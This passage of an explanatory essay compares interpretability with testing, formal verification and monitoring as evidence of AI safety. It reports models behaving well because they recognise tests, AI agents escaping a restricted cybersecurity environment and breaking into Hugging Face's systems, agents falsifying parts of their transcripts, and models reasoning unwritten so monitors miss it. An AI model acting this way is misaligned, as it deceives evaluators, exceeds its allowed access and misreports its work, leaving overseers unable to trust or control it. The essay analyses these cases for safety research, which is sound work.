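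His alternative is to combine methods that are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Developers can have another model read a model's written reasoning, ask many copies of the model the same question and look for inconsistencies, or create situations that tempt it to misbehave. An older post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, went further and claimed that other methods would probably do better at anything people want to use interpretability for. Krishnan similarly complains that people mistake one possible solution for the problem. Nanda rejects the post's conclusion because evidence from inside a model can reveal things that its outputs don't.

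In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at DeepMind therefore announced that they had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would judge methods by whether they helped with particular safety tasks. Their leading example was Anthropic's work on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

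The researchers found the direction by comparing the model's activations on just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Their understanding of the model was very incomplete, but looking inside it still let them correct a misleading safety test. But subtracting a direction can have side effects, so researchers also have to check that the intervention didn't itself cause the bad behaviour.

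### How developers used it in 2026

By late 2026, Anthropic was reading its models' internal states as part of its safety assessments. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how much the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that this had influenced a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

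cheema objects that the published results don't show how the model would have behaved otherwise. This is a fair objection. If the model made a safer choice in those transcripts because it recognised a test, the audit underestimated the danger. The figure of 43% can't settle this, whereas the experiment on Sonnet 4.5 at least measured a change in behaviour.

Other evidence from 2026 favours simpler methods. In July, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI concluded that its monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the monitoring wasn't running at the time. If OpenAI is right, a monitor that only read the agents' text would have been enough to warn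 the security team.

Text records can also be unreliable. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, relied on about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out that it had missed more skilful attempts. Henry notes that neither OpenAI's report nor METR's mentions anyone examining the model's internal activations.

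Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. One 2025 reply to Nanda had predicted this difficulty and criticised him for relying too much on written reasoning.

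Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. But Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks. It now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of incidents.

The two companies' teams have therefore become more alike since the spring of 2025. Both now look for partial understanding that helps with a specific problem, and they disagree more about how much to expect from looking inside models than about whether to do it. Nanda's doubt about clean results still applies as Amodei's target date approaches, because explaining some incidents after they happen does not show that a method can detect most problems beforehand.

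### Testing, proof and monitoring

Other methods can provide evidence of safety without explaining a model, but each has its own gaps.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | how often the model fails on cases like those tested | unfamiliar cases, and models that recognise a test |
| Formal verification | that no input in a defined set breaks a defined rule | harms that nobody has written into the rule |
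| Monitoring | misbehaviour while it happens | anything the monitor can't read, and harm too fast to stop |
| Explanation | reliance on something nobody suspected | whatever the explanation leaves out |

Testing gives the clearest numbers on how often a model fails. If a model makes no serious mistake in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. This holds only if future cases resemble the tested ones and the model behaves the same way outside tests. The first condition would not have held for the pneumonia networks, and the second did not hold for Sonnet 4.5.

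Formal verification proves that a result holds for every input in a given range, instead of testing samples. Under the lender's original formula, if the true income of the applicant with €40,000 and two missed payments could be up to €10,000 higher or lower, the score must lie between 2 × 3 − 6 = 0 and 2 × 5 − 6 = 4. The lender would refuse every applicant in this range, and testing individual incomes could not establish this as completely. Computers can make similar calculations for some neural networks by working out the range of values each layer can produce. Tsipras and colleagues mention robust training methods whose results can sometimes be verified formally.

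A proof covers only the rule that somebody wrote down. A network could be provably insensitive to small errors in a patient's heart rate and still recommend sending people with asthma home. Explanations can suggest what to prove or enforce. Caruana and colleagues saw on a graph that predicted risk fell after the age of 100, probably because the data included so few people that old. This suggested a rule that risk should never fall with age. In later slides, Caruana proposed building that rule into the model.

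Explainability is therefore not necessary for safety in every system. People can make a simple device safe by limiting what it can do, whether or not they can explain each of its outputs. For models that recognise tests and reason without writing anything down, examining their internals may become necessary, but the work on Sonnet 4.5 suggests that this can be useful long before it produces an explanation. Explainability is also not sufficient for safety, because the researchers who understood the asthma rule still had to change the model or refuse to use it.

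Developers already treat explainability as one source of evidence for safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines it with experience with earlier models, limits on what models can do covertly, and monitoring to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving the models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.
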